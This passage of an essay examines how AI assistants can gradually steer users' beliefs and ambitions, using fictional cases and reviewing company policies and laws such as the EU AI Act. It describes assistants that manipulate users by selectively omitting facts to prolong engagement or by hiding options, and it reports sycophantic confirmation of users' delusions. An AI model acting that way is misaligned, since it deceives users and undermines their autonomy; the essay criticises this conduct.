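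OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise for users' benefit instead of revenue or time on the site that does them no good. If OpenAI can measure benefit separately from use, optimising for benefit would address the cause of Owen's trouble more directly than the red line would. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'.

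OpenAI once had a simpler rule. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the models' default behaviours. Taken literally, this would have discouraged the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. It would also have done little for Owen, because his assistant changed his mind without trying to.

Askell and Carlsmith address the problem more directly in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. They ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, to avoid sycophancy, and not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have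 said they want to improve.

This covers slow change in principle, but the test of endorsement resembles the one Beth passed even when her assistant hid her alternatives. Claude also has to judge a person's long-term flourishing from only the part of their life that appears in the conversation. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match their ideals, and the study of 1.5 million conversations found cases in which it confirmed users' claims to be prophets.

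Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. Since September 2025 it has included a warning threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold covers change over a series of interactions, which is an advantage over rules about single replies, but a case like Owen's lost interest in woodwork would fall far below it. The company uses the threshold to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and it doesn't set a standard for how an assistant should treat an individual user.

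### What the law covers

Unlike these promises, the European Union's AI Act has legal force. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of its ban on manipulative AI. The adopted version, Article 5(1)(a), is very similar and has applied since February 2025. The ban covers only systems that meet several conditions, and the later ones are harder to establish in Owen's case.

The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. "Subliminal" is a poor fit because Owen read every message, although he couldn't see the pattern of omissions. "Purposefully" also fits poorly, because the company wanted long conversations and had no plans for his career. The European Commission's guidelines help his case a little, since they recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

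These techniques must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A year of one-sided facts plausibly had that effect, which is enough even if nobody intended it. The distortion must also cause the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Owen made a decision when he accepted the job in account management, but losing his desire to make furniture doesn't count as one. He would also struggle to prove what he would have done without the assistant.

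Finally, the decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Under the Act's introductory text, harm can build up over time and need not be intended, which fits a gradual change. But the text is mainly about harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests. Owen's case may not qualify, because he is healthy and earns more than a trainee would.

So gradual identity change would probably fall outside the ban unless it also made someone ill or poorer. The ban might not even cover the assistant that hid Beth's invitation. It deceived her and caused a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken, but a court might find that she suffered little harm, since she is content as a cellist. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and doesn't require a manipulative technique. It could protect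 teenagers from a system that exploited their inexperience, but Mina's assistant was honest and didn't exploit any vulnerability.

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services address dependence more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covers services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It forbids providers from designing these services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It also requires them to watch for signs of dependence and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Controlling someone's psychology is closer to self-actualisation harm than anything in Article 5. But the draft also requires a kind of steering itself, because it expects providers to train these systems on data that reflects core socialist values.

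American states have mostly legislated against more immediate dangers. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar aims and also requires operators to suggest a break at least every three hours to users they know are minors. These duties might save lives, but they would make no difference to Owen, whose longest conversations last about an hour. It is also uncertain whether an assistant he mostly uses for emails and planning would count as a companion.

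### Is helping people grow just more steering?

An assistant that makes Mina write her own list before it helps her is also steering her. Its designers decided that practice at choosing is good for a sixteen-year-old, though she didn't ask for it. A system that warns Owen he is drifting has the same problem, because someone had to decide what counts as drift. If he has outgrown woodwork, the warning pushes him towards an ambition he no longer has.

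Piumsomboon tries to avoid this by regulating only how a system influences people, leaving them to choose their own values, but concedes that this isn't neutral. Choosing which consequences to show someone involves a judgement about what matters. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and policy, criticises Anthropic's constitution on related grounds, arguing that its emphasis on privacy, self-determination and individual well-being reflects the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If Beth saw the family law practice as her place in life, an assistant that kept inviting her to find her own path might be more intrusive than one that flattered her.

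Askell and Carlsmith answer that Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. They point out that people commonly see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. This approach is reasonable where traditions agree, as most do about flattery, but it gives less guidance in Beth's case, where her parents and her friends could both claim to be supporting her growth.

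The objection defeats any claim that an assistant built for growth is neutral, but it is weaker against some remedies than others. People can object that Owen's assistant chose which facts to tell him based on how long they kept him talking, without needing a theory of the good life. Ending that practice, or showing him what the assistant has stored, doesn't promote any particular future for him. Inviting him to reconsider his career is more intrusive, so it seems right that the assistant should do this only if he asks.

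Piumsomboon proposes something similar, preferring information and gentle nudges to deterrence, and allowing stronger measures only if the user has chosen them and can reverse them. Brooke, one of the fictional students, asks the system to require a second confirmation before late-night gaming on weekdays. The weakness is that Brooke may no longer want at 21 a rule she chose at 20. If her permission expired every few months, the system would at least have to ask her again.

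### Undoing a change

If Owen found out what his assistant did, restoring his old ambition, the most obvious repair, would take another campaign of influence. An assistant that spent the next year praising woodwork and leaving out the low pay would be treating him the same way as before. It would also be assuming that he was right at 23, though he might have lost interest in furniture for good reasons of his own.

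A better aim is to make him able to choose again. He could start with the log, an explanation of how the assistant selected its facts, and the encouraging facts it left out. The company should delete the note that he isn't practical, so that the next conversation doesn't start from it. Information alone may not be enough, though, and he would learn more about whether he still cares about making things by spending a month of evenings in a workshop. If he can't spare the time or afford the fees, the company might reasonably pay, although the laws described above would do little to help him force it to.

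Taking the assistant away could do further damage, particularly to people who depend on it emotionally. When the developers of the companion app Replika added safety measures that made its characters colder, some users said they were heartbroken and compared the change to losing a loved one. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers explain such changes openly and involve users in making them. For someone who has confided almost entirely in an assistant for a year, it would probably be kinder to make the change gradually and arrange for other people to help beforehand.

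Some losses can't be undone. The woman who gave up writing at fifteen can start again at twenty-five, but she can't get back ten years of practice. A traineeship may have gone to someone else, and a friend whom Owen stopped seeing may not want to resume the friendship. Other changes may not need undoing. If Owen reads the log, spends his month in the workshop and still prefers account management, he still has grounds to complain about how he came to that preference, but it is now his own.
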